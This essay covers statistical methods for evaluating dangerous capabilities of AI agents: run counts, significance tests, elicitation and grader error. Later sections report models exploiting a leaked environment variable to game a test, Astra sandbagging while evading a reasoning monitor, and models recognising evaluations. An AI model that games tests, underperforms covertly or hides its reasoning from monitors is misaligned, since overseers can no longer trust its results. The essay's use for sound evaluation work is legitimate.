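Averages can also hide worse performance on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. If a developer lifts restrictions on an old model because a new one has a higher average, it could overlook an attack that only the old model performs well.

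Failures across a suite are just as easy to misread, because a low average can hide a much higher success rate on one task. Suppose an agent fails all ten runs on each of 20 tasks. The 95% upper bound on its average success rate over those tasks is 1.5%. Yet an agent with a 26% success rate on one task and zero on the rest would still fail all 200 runs about 5% of the time. The results are weaker evidence about similar tasks outside the suite. Even if further runs proved that the agent can never solve any of the 20, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks it can solve in the wider population would be 14%.

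D'Oro and colleagues use a performance profile, a curve that gives, for each success rate from 0 to 100%, the share of apps on which the agent does at least that well. Evaluators can draw the same curve over individual tasks to distinguish agents with the same average. For example, an agent that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest has a different curve from one that solves each task 10% of the time. AISI similarly distinguishes a model's reach, the hardest tasks it can solve, from its reliability on them.

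Reporting whether the agent solved any task at all, instead of the average, would err in the other direction by making weak agents look capable. An agent with a 1% success rate on each of 20 tasks has an 87% chance of at least one success in ten runs of each, and every added task raises that chance. Evaluators can avoid this by naming, before testing starts, the tasks that would change a decision and the success rate that would matter on each, then running those tasks enough times to tell whether the agent reaches that rate.

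## Testing whether one agent is better than another

An earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. AISI wrote that the newer checkpoint delivered stronger cyber results, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls it "much stronger". Both may well be right, but ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to establish that the success rate doubled.

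### Three successes against six

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two agents are equally good. The p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis is true, of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

For counts of successes the standard choice is Fisher's exact test. The 20 runs on The Last Ones include nine successes. If the checkpoints are equally good, those nine successes are as likely to fall on any nine of the 20 runs as on any other nine, so the chance that exactly x of them belong to the newer checkpoint is

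C(10, x) · C(10, 9 − x) / C(20, 9).

The probabilities for x from 6 to 9 add up to 18.5%. A split at least as lopsided in favour of the earlier checkpoint is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37. Two equally good checkpoints with nine successes between them would differ by at least this much in over a third of cases.

The p-value of 0.37 is not the probability that the checkpoints are equally good. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior on each success rate would give a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint is better, though this prior assigns zero probability to the two rates being exactly equal. A confidence interval for the difference is more useful than either number. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range from the newer checkpoint being 12 percentage points worse to it being 60 points better.

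On AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, the newer checkpoint solved the range in 3 of 10 runs and the earlier one never solved it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten runs there, the p-value for that range alone is 0.21. An exact test that uses both ranges, but compares the checkpoints only within each range, gives a p-value of 0.07. Together, the two ranges are therefore stronger evidence of an improvement than The Last Ones alone, but the size of the improvement remains very uncertain.

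### How many runs a comparison needs

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, distinguish two errors. A Type I error is claiming a difference that does not exist, and a Type II error is missing one that does. Making one less likely tends to make the other more likely. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a given size when there is one.

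With ten runs of each agent, power is very low. The newer checkpoint would have needed to succeed in 9 of 10 runs to differ significantly from 3 of 10. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time.

For 80% power at the 5% level, the usual approximation for the number of runs of each agent is

n = [1.96 · √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

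where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and m is their mean. For 30% and 60% it gives 42. Fisher's test is more cautious than the approximation and needs nearly 50.

| True success rates | Runs of each agent for 80% power |
| --- | --- |
| 30% and 60% | 42 |
| 30% and 45% | 163 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |

At $85 a run, the first comparison costs about $7,000 and the last about $394,000. A doubling is much harder to detect when successes are rare, as they usually are when a dangerous ability first appears. Very large differences take few runs to detect. If one agent always succeeds at a task and the other always fails, four runs of each give a p-value of 0.03 under Fisher's test. With three runs of each on one task, the p-value can't fall below 0.1, so the difference can never be significant at the 5% level.

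Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With ten runs of each agent, an observed gap must be at least 50 points to be significant. If the true gap is 30 points, every significant result will overstate it.

A non-significant result does not show that two agents are equally good. Even if both checkpoints had succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% interval for the difference would extend from 36 percentage points worse to 36 percentage points better. To show that two agents are about equal, an evaluator has to choose the largest difference that would not matter and collect enough runs to rule out anything larger.

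### How fuzzing researchers reached wrong conclusions

Researchers who develop fuzzers usually have to show that a new one beats an old one. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers that made such claims and found problems in every one. Seventeen did not report how many times each fuzzer was run, and Klees and colleagues inferred from context that it was once. Of the 15 that reported repeated runs, 12 gave no measure of how much the results varied.

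To find out whether this mattered, they compared a popular fuzzer, AFL, with an improved version, AFLFast. They tested both on five programs, generally with at least 30 runs of 24 hours for each set-up, and used more than 50,000 hours of processor time in all.

Comparing single runs of two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, could give the wrong result. On the program nm, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs while one AFLFast run found around 800. The medians over all runs were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast, with a p-value below 10⁻¹³. On the video program FFmpeg, an unlucky choice of runs could have given either fuzzer a lead of hundreds of crashes, but the medians were 382.5 and 369.5 and the difference was not significant. On gif2png, AFLFast led by 51 crashes to 39, but even with thirty runs the difference was not significant.

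The choice of starting input mattered as much as the number of runs. A fuzzer begins with one or more example files and alters them at random. AFLFast's large lead on nm came from runs that started with an empty file. When both fuzzers started with a small valid program file, the medians were 24 and 23. On FFmpeg, a simplified AFL that ignored which code its inputs reached found no crashes when it started with an empty file, but 5,000 when it started with a valid video. With the same video, AFL found 102 crashes and AFLFast found 129.

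A longer time limit reversed one result. In another test on nm, with three sample files to start from, AFLFast found a median of four crashes after six hours and AFL found none. After 24 hours, AFL led by 14 to 8. Both differences were highly significant, so more runs at either time limit would only have strengthened a conclusion that the results at the other limit contradict.

Counting crashes was also misleading, because one bug can cause thousands of them. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 supposedly distinct inputs that crashed the program cxxfilt and ran them on 812 versions of it to find which fix stopped each crash. Nearly all the crashes came from nine bugs. AFLFast's lead in crashes had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰, while its lead in bugs was small and had a p-value of 0.066.

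For agents, the starting input corresponds to the prompt and the initial state of the environment, the time limit to the run budget, and the crash count to any score used as a proxy for the harmful act. An evaluator who compares two agents on steps completed at a single token limit risks the same reversals. AISI reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, so a comparison at a low limit can understate how much a new model has improved.

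Klees and colleagues recommend repeating runs and applying a statistical test, using several starting inputs, running each trial for at least 24 hours and plotting results over time, and testing on programs whose bugs are already known. They compared only one pair of fuzzers on five programs, so their experiments show that these choices can reverse a conclusion, but not how often that happens.

### Rankings that change from one campaign to the next

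In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues measured where the variation comes from. They first altered a fuzzer so that it no longer ran any target program. The number of inputs it processed in 23 hours still had a standard deviation of 1.8% of the average on their own server and 3.6% on Google's cloud.

They then fixed the fuzzer's random seed, made it take its inputs in a set order, and tested it on 20 real programs, with about 100 runs on most of them. The runs still differed, and on one colour-management library the fuzzer processed between 4 million and 195 million inputs per run. Across the 20 programs, the relative variation was not detectably smaller than with the standard random settings.

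The fuzzer gives priority to inputs that run quickly, so tiny differences in timing change which input it picks next, and the runs diverge. In one case, Zhang and colleagues traced the divergence to a system call that occasionally failed, so the fuzzer kept an input in some runs and discarded it in others. Rounding errors make an agent's runs diverge at temperature 0 in much the same way.

They also analysed nine campaigns from 2021 that compared the same 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs, with about 20 runs in each campaign. Researchers usually rank fuzzers by the median amount of code they reach. This ranking stayed the same across all nine campaigns on only one program. On another, a fuzzer that came second in one campaign came ninth in a repeat. Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on the program curl on May 25 and lost to it on May 29.

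Requiring all 11 fuzzers to stay in the same order is a strict standard, because two nearly equal fuzzers can swap places without misleading anyone. On some programs, only a few fuzzers changed rank. But the claim that a new fuzzer is the best is often based on one such campaign, and a change from second place to ninth is too large to dismiss.

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs of each fuzzer that a comparison needs:

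n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (6 · [Φ(δ / (√2 · σ)) − 1/2]²).

Here δ is the difference between the two averages, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The values z₁₋α and z₁₋β are the normal quantiles for the accepted Type I error rate α and Type II error rate β. If results are normally distributed, Φ(δ / (√2 · σ)) is the probability that a random run of the better fuzzer beats a random run of the other. The closer this probability is to one half, the more runs the comparison needs.

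They allow a 5% chance of each kind of error, which means 95% power instead of the usual 80%, so the numerator divided by 6 is 1.80. Detecting a 5% improvement then takes about 27 runs of each fuzzer if the standard deviation is 5% of the average, and about 95 if it is 10%.

Across 20 programs, 20 runs were enough to separate 54.63% of fuzzer pairs. Another 30% needed more than 20 runs but no more than the pooled campaigns contained, and the remaining 15% needed more than that. These calculations assume that the observed gap between two fuzzers is the true one. If two fuzzers are equal, no number of runs is enough to separate them, and the formula returns a large number that depends on chance. For one pair on the program whose ranking did not change, it gives more than 29,000 runs.

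Zhang and colleagues recommend running a small pilot study to find the programs on which fuzzers differ clearly, and then using those for the main experiment, rather than expecting everyone to run thousands of repetitions. This works for agents too, because tasks that both agents always solve or both always fail add nothing to a comparison. However, the evaluator should discard the pilot runs and make fresh ones, since some tasks will have looked informative only by luck. Tasks chosen this way also exaggerate the typical difference between two agents, so the results can show which agent is better on those tasks but shouldn't be used to estimate an average success rate.

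### The same problem with agents

On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete passes a comparison needs. For two agents whose scores have the same standard deviation σ between passes and a true gap of Δ, the number of passes of each is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²,

or about 16σ²/Δ², for 80% power. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 9 passes of each agent, and a gap of 1 point takes about 36. Since each pass has 500 runs, the second comparison needs 18,000 runs per agent. If an evaluator makes only one pass of each, an agent that is truly 2 points better will come out behind about 17% of the time.

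These figures apply only to claims about the same 500 tasks. Thirty-six passes may be enough to establish a one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified without showing that the agent leads on software tasks in general.

A single task can need just as many repetitions. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late and asked them to improve it. Each program's score was the probability that it ranked a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agents had never seen. The original program scored 0.7148.

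They combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six agents 52 times. After they excluded ten runs that broke the task's data rules, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same agent was 0.0107, so repeating a run changed the score about as much as switching agents.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then calculated what a smaller study would have found. They compared the average of every possible set of three runs from one agent with that of every such set from another agent that used the same model. The agent with the lower overall average scored higher in 28% to 44% of these comparisons. By the same 16σ²/Δ² rule, detecting the difference between the scaffolds that differed most would take 39 runs of each on one model and 113 on another. Because they picked the widest gaps after seeing the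 data, the number of runs needed is probably higher.

The experiment could detect a larger effect. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the bigger GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091, about seven standard errors. But someone who ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time. The gain also shrank to 0.0027 on flights from the following year, and detecting a gain that small would take about 82 runs of each model.

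The runs with the two models took place on consecutive days, so a change at the company hosting them could have contributed to the gain. An earlier, smaller test with overlapping runs found a similar gain, which makes this unlikely. A better design alternates between the agents throughout the experiment, so that server load and software updates affect both equally.

### Which test suits which data

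Fisher's exact test is for results with only two outcomes, such as success and failure. For numerical results, such as a score, a running time or a cost, *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues, 2021) follows Arcuri and Briand in recommending the Mann–Whitney U test. This test depends only on how the runs rank from lowest to highest, so a few extreme values have little influence. The more familiar t-test compares averages and assumes that the data follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for running times in a small sample. In one of Arcuri and Briand's examples, random testing finds its first failure after 24, 2 and 274 test cases, and the average of 100 is far from all three.

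An evaluator should report an effect size with each test, because a p-value depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the difference. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant. For the Mann–Whitney test, the usual effect size is Vargha and Delaney's Â₁₂. It compares every run of one agent with every run of the other and gives the share of pairs in which the first agent did better, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither agent tends to do better. For success-or-failure results, Paaßen and colleagues recommend the odds ratio. The newer Mythos checkpoint had six successes and four failures, and the earlier one had three successes and seven failures, so the odds ratio is (6/4)/(3/7), or 3.5. For a safety decision, the difference in success rates is easier to interpret.

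A rank test can favor the agent with the higher average cost. Suppose one agent costs $1 on nine runs out of ten and $100 on the tenth, while another always costs $5. The first is cheaper in 90% of pairs, but its average cost is $10.90. An attacker who makes many runs pays about the average per run, so an evaluator asking which agent is cheaper to use should compare averages, for example with a permutation test. The evaluator shuffles the agents' labels among the runs thousands of times and counts how often the difference in average cost is at least as large as the real one. If an agent gives up early, the failed run should not be ranked as a quick success because it used few tokens.

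When both agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. Some tasks are hard for both agents, and subtracting one agent's success rate from the other's on each task removes the effect of this shared difficulty. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √N, where N is the number of tasks.

Suppose two agents each attempt 20 tasks ten times. One agent succeeds 10% of the time on half of the tasks and 80% on the rest, and the other is 10 points better on every task. If the evaluator treats the two averages as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 11.6 points, and the 10-point lead looks like noise. A paired calculation, which uses the difference between the agents on each task, gives a standard error of 3.5 points, so the same data are good evidence that the second agent is better.

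With one run per task, McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the agents' results differ. If a new agent solves 12 tasks that the old one failed and fails 3 that the old one solved, the evaluator calculates how often 15 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which gives a p-value of 0.035. In a suite of 96 tasks, the new agent could have solved 59 in total and the old one 50. Fisher's test on those totals would give a p-value above 0.2, because it ignores which tasks each agent solved.

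| Results | Test | Size of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success or failure, one task | Fisher's exact test | Difference in success rates, odds ratio |
| Scores or times, one task | Mann–Whitney U test | Â₁₂ |
| Average costs, one task | Permutation test | Difference in averages |
| Success or failure, one run on each shared task | McNemar's test | Difference in share of tasks solved |
| Several runs on each shared task | Paired t-test or paired permutation test | Average difference per task |

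### Many comparisons at once

Every extra comparison is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. If you compare two equally good agents separately on each of 20 tasks at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 64%. The 11 fuzzers in the nine campaigns form 55 pairs, so comparing every pair on each of 22 programs takes 1,210 tests. About 60 of those could be significant by chance even if all the fuzzers were equally good.

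The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, then multiplies the lowest by the number of comparisons, the next by one less than that number, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first result above 0.05 and counts that comparison and all later ones as non-significant.

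Correcting for multiple comparisons changed a conclusion in the study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, who tested whether switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to DeepSeek 4.1 Flash helped some scaffolds more than others. Hermes gained 0.0059 more from the switch than OpenCode did, and the 95% interval for that difference just excluded zero. But this was one of three comparisons between scaffolds, and Holm's method raised its p-value to 0.095, so the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level.

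In safety work, these corrections make an evaluator more likely to miss a real increase in danger. With ten runs of each agent on 20 tasks, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025. If the old agent failed a task every time, the new one would have to succeed in at least eight of ten runs to count as better. A sensible compromise is to treat any suspicious task as a reason for more testing, without a correction, and then do enough fresh runs on that task to determine whether the new agent is better at it. The evaluator should apply the correction when publishing claims drawn from a search through many results.

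### When a safety decision needs a comparison

Many safety decisions depend on what the new agent can do, regardless of what the old one could do. If a developer requires stronger safeguards for agents with a success rate above 5%, each Mythos checkpoint would need them based on its own results, whether or not the newer one is better.

Comparing two agents can even distract from the important result. If an old agent failed all ten runs and a new one succeeds once in ten, a verified success shows that the new agent can do the task. But Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1, which a reader might take to mean that nothing has changed.

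Other decisions do need a comparison. To learn whether a chatbot helps novices carry out a dangerous procedure, an evaluator needs a group that works without it, because some novices might succeed anyway. Forecasts of how fast capabilities are growing also depend on differences between models. An evaluator who wants the best performance from a model has to compare scaffolds.

Statistical significance matters little when an evaluator is choosing between scaffolds. Arcuri and Briand point out that someone who must use one of two techniques of similar cost should take the one that performed better, whatever the p-value. If the two are equally good, the evaluator loses little by choosing either. But the chosen scaffold's observed success rate is probably too high because luck helped it win, so the evaluator should measure the rate again with new runs.

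The hardest comparative claim to support is that a new model is no more dangerous than one already in use. A developer might make this claim to justify keeping the existing safeguards, but a non-significant difference between two small samples does not support it. If both models succeed 30% of the time, about 260 runs of each give an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than 10 percentage points, with a 5% risk of ruling it out wrongly. At $85 a run, that costs about $44,000. If the new model seems unable to do the task at all, it is much cheaper to put an upper bound on its success rate without running the old model. If it fails in all 59 of 59 runs, its success rate is below 5% at 95% confidence, and the runs cost about $5,000.

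## Errors that more runs do not remove

Confidence intervals, upper bounds and significance tests account only for random error, the difference between the observed success rate and the rate the same set-up would produce over endless runs. More runs reduce this error. Systematic error is the difference between the set-up's long-run rate and the rate the evaluator wants to know, such as the success rate of an attacker's agent. It comes from how the evaluator prompts the agent, builds the tasks or grades the results, so it stays the same however many times the evaluator runs the same set-up.

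Suppose a model can break into a test network in 8% of runs when skilled people write its prompts and tools, but in 0.1% of runs when an evaluator uses a short generic prompt. If the evaluator does 300 runs, there is a 74% chance that all of them fail, in which case the evaluator correctly calculates a 95% upper bound of 1% on the success rate. This bound holds for the model with the generic prompt, but an attacker with the better prompts and tools would succeed at eight times that rate. Ten runs with those prompts and tools would have had a 57% chance of producing at least one success, and 30 runs a 92% chance.

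If a set-up's long-run rate is m, and it differs from the rate of interest by b, the average squared error of the observed rate after n runs is

b² + m(1 − m)/n.

More runs reduce only the random error. Suppose faults in the set-up lower an agent's measured success rate from 10% to 6%, a systematic error of 4 points. After 35 runs, the random error is typically also 4 points. After 350 runs, the random error is 1.3 points, but the systematic error is still 4.

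### What a small budget adds

The evaluator drew the wrong conclusion from the 300 runs because of weak elicitation, meaning that too little effort went into getting the model's best performance. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, costing less than $36. It assumed the attacker had no stronger model and no human hints. The agent used the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking challenges from a competition for high-school students. With a limit of 20 rounds of interaction, a single run solved an average of 58% of the 36 test tasks.

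Wei and colleagues compared five ways to spend the budget:

| Method | What the attacker does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated runs | Retries from a fresh start, up to 33 times | Unsolved tasks fall from 15.1 to 7.3 after ten tries |
| Longer runs | Allows more rounds per run | Gains stop at 40 rounds |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model revise its prompt after each failure, up to 15 times | Unsolved tasks fall from 16.2 to 6.7 after ten tries |
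| Self-training | Trains the model on 33 of its own successful runs | Better than the original model, but too much training makes its attempts less varied |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign its own scaffold | Better single runs, with large swings between designs |

The reported gain is more than 40%, with the largest improvement from prompt refinement. This is a relative gain, from 58% of the tasks solved to at least 81%. Ten plain repeats solve about 80%, so nearly all the improvement comes from retrying, which pass@k captures. After ten tries, prompt refinement is ahead of plain repeats by only 0.6 of a task.

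The confidence intervals don't show whether that small lead would hold on other tasks, because Wei and colleagues resampled the runs but not the tasks. With 36 tasks and a score of 80%, the standard error for hacking tasks in general could be as high as 6.7 points. The study is good evidence that a score from single runs understates what an attacker with a small budget can do, but weak evidence that refining the prompt works better than simply repeating the run. An attacker who gets only one attempt at a target has to rely on longer runs or on improving the agent beforehand. Self-training alone took 7.1 of the eight hours in the budget.

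These percentages come from a 2025 result with a model far weaker than today's, but the choice of scaffold still matters with stronger models. The organisation ARC Prize, quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, and 99% when a new adapter connected it to the test. The format of a test may matter too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that evaluators who rely on multiple-choice questions will misjudge dangerous knowledge, although its experiments used other safety properties as stand-ins.

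To check for weak elicitation, Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of tries and rounds until the results level off, and publishing evidence of the plateau. This is sensible, but a plateau from increasing one doesn't rule out gains from increasing the other. In their own experiment, longer runs stopped helping at 40 rounds, but more tries still increased the number of tasks solved.

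### Refusals counted as inability

A model may fail a test because it declines to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, below the warning threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, the score rose to 90%.

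The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so which side of the threshold the model fell on depended on the scoring of the 16 questions it declined. Excluding those questions instead gives 38 of 44, or 86%, but this assumes that the model would have done equally well on them. It might not have, since it probably declined the most dangerous questions.

Counting refusals as successes gives a cautious upper limit for one model but distorts comparisons between models. A model that refuses more often gets a higher adjusted score even if it is no more capable. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the system card, argues that the few large increases in Astra's biology scores are probably artefacts of this scoring method.

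A more direct check is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained without the usual refusals. Anthropic tested both versions of Claude Opus 5 on running online influence campaigns. The released model refused, while the helpful-only version attempted the work but fell well below the capability needed to run a campaign by itself. Together, these results support a claim about ability, which the refusals alone could not. But a helpful-only version is a different model and isn't always stronger. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35, so OpenAI reported the higher score.

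Some products send a refused request to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how, when Claude Fable 5 declined a request, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code passed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would have unknowingly measured a mixture of two models.

### Broken tasks and unreliable graders

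Wei and colleagues removed ten of the 100 InterCode tasks because their agent had no way to solve them. Seven needed servers that no longer ran, two required the agent to see images, and one lacked a file. Three hundred failures on such a task would produce a 1% upper bound on the success rate, but that bound would carry no information about the agent. To catch such tasks, a person or a reference solution should complete every task in the exact environment the agent will use.

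A faulty task can also be too easy. In OpenAI's test of Astra on a hardened browser, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that the test build lacked some of the released version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the released version, which took another 12 hours. Without that second step, the result would have overstated what Astra had done.

Graders make two kinds of error. If a grader recognises a share s of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures, the recorded success rate is

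p·s + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose a grader accepts a share s = 80% of successes and a share f = 1% of failures. An agent with a true success rate of 50% appears to succeed 40.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.5% appears to succeed 1.4% of the time. An agent that can't do the task will be credited with three successes in 300 runs on average. Missed successes therefore matter most when the agent is strong, and false successes matter most when it is weak. If s and f are known, the true rate can be recovered by subtracting f from the recorded rate and dividing by s − f, but when successes are rare, a small mistake in f makes the corrected rate badly wrong. It is safer to check every recorded success by hand, which takes little time if there are few, along with a random sample of the failures.

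OpenAI found a fault of this kind in SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents look for flaws in browser software. The public grader could not accurately trace an agent's evidence to the flaw behind it, which capped scores. OpenAI added a second agent that studies the whole run and tests whether repairing the relevant file makes the evidence fail. That agent can also make mistakes, so its error rates need checking.

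### Successes that come from cheating

In another of OpenAI's tests, models had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Transcripts showed that some early versions of the model had inferred the number from an environment variable whose name included "single_true". Knowing that exactly one protein binds gives a random guess a 20% chance of being right, which is close to the 30% that OpenAI used as a warning threshold.

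Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known browser flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but recalled a different published flaw and broke in through that one. OpenAI warns that such recall may have inflated the score, and it built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

Whether a shortcut should count depends on whether an attacker could use it too. A variable name that gives away the answer exists only in the test, so a success that relies on it is false evidence of ability. But a target's software may well contain a second real flaw, and an intruder could use either one. ExploitGym's graders reject any success that used a flaw other than the intended one. That is right for measuring a particular skill, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can break in should record those successes separately.

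### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, for instance to avoid restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. To check whether it could detect this, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

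This experiment shows an ability, not an inclination, because Astra was following instructions. But there is separate evidence that it often recognises tests. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 51% at the highest setting. For this reason, Apollo considered its findings of low misbehaviour to be weak evidence. More runs would not help, because a model that recognises the test and holds back can do so every time.

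One way to check for sandbagging is to search transcripts for signs that the model held back. According to *Sandbagging*, Anthropic had a model grade 1,000 evaluation transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview for such signs, 597 of them from a helpful-only version. Given the Astra result, this kind of search can find careless sandbagging but can't rule out skilled sandbagging.

Comparing scores provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. If a model does much worse on a dangerous task than on harmless tasks that need the same skills, or worse than its predecessor, the evaluator should find out why. On the protein-binding test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra scored zero. The cause may well be innocent, but the drop would justify a closer look if the test still mattered to a decision.

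### Runs that share a fault

When one hidden fault affects every run, such as a missing tool or a blocked network port, the runs are not independent. Let q be the probability of a fault that makes them all fail. The probability of n failures is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n.

If there is a probability q that a fault makes every run fail, the probability of seeing only failures never falls below q, however many runs there are. If q is 5%, no number of failed runs can exclude any success rate at 95% confidence, because the fault alone would produce that result 5% of the time. If q is 2%, 300 failures with no successes still give an upper bound of 1.2% on the success rate, close to the 1% from the usual formula.

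Splitting the runs into independent batches helps more than adding runs. Suppose two people separately prepare 150 runs each on different machines, so that a fault in one batch doesn't make a fault in the other more likely. If each batch has a 5% chance of a fatal fault, the chance that both have one is only 0.25%, and if all 300 runs fail, the upper bound on the agent's success rate is 1.1%. The benefit disappears if both people copy the same faulty configuration file.

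### Practice challenges and real attacks

Most evaluations measure a proxy for the harm, and fuzzing researchers have disputed how far to trust such proxies. A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, so researchers often rank fuzzers by coverage, the amount of a program's code that their inputs reach. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested whether ranking fuzzers by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by bugs found. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each fuzzer-program pair, which took about 13 years of processor time. They identified 235 distinct bugs from 341,595 bug reports.

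Coverage and the number of bugs found rose together, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. But the ranking of the ten fuzzers by coverage had a correlation of only 0.50 with their ranking by bugs found. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage was worse at finding bugs on some of the programs, usually 10% to 20%.

The two correlations measure different things. The first mostly reflects that a fuzzer finds more bugs as it reaches more code during a campaign. A fuzzer that reaches more code than another may still find fewer bugs, because it may reach different code or test it less thoroughly. Running more campaigns did not resolve the disagreement. On the ten programs with 60 campaigns per fuzzer, agreement barely improved beyond 20 campaigns.

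*In Bugs We Trust* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, 2026) offers another explanation, which is that bug counts are themselves an unreliable way to rank fuzzers. The researchers repeatedly divided the programs into two random halves and ranked the fuzzers on each. For nine of the fuzzers from the 2022 study, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.37 when they were based on bugs and 0.84 when they were based on coverage. Coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bugs did, with a correlation of 0.63. On Magma, a benchmark designed for counting bugs, coverage and bugs predicted the other half's bug ranking about equally well, at 0.61 and 0.60.

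This weakens the case against coverage, since part of the disagreement found in 2022 arose because bugs were scarce. For agents, practice challenges correspond to coverage and real attacks to bugs. Challenges are plentiful and easy to grade, so a large set of them may well rank agents more reliably than a few real attacks.

A safety decision often needs more than a ranking, however. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes that measures of cyber capability do not estimate the real-world risk of autonomous attacks. The evidence on Astra also varied between tests. On Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none of the seven hardest, and no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. In tests by OpenAI's own experts, it broke a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The experts let it use up to 64 subordinate agents at once, so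 better elicitation may explain part of the difference. An evaluator can use practice challenges to decide when a model needs direct tests on real software, but shouldn't skip those tests because the model scored poorly on the challenges.

### The best of many scaffolds

Good elicitation means trying many scaffolds, which introduces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose an evaluator runs ten scaffolds 20 times each and reports the best result. If every scaffold has a true success rate of 10%, the best observed rate will average 21%, because the evaluator has selected the luckiest scaffold. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Running each scaffold more times reduces the error, but trying more scaffolds increases it.

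The remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of runs and measure its success rate on another. If the claim covers new tasks, the second set should also use new tasks. Wei and colleagues did this in part, by developing their agents on 54 tasks and testing them on the other 36. But to compare the five methods, they picked each method's best result on the test tasks within the budget, so luck may account for some of the reported gain.

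A verified success during the search still counts even if the success rate on the fresh runs is lower. That rate applies only to the best scaffold the evaluator found, so an attacker who searches for longer may do better.

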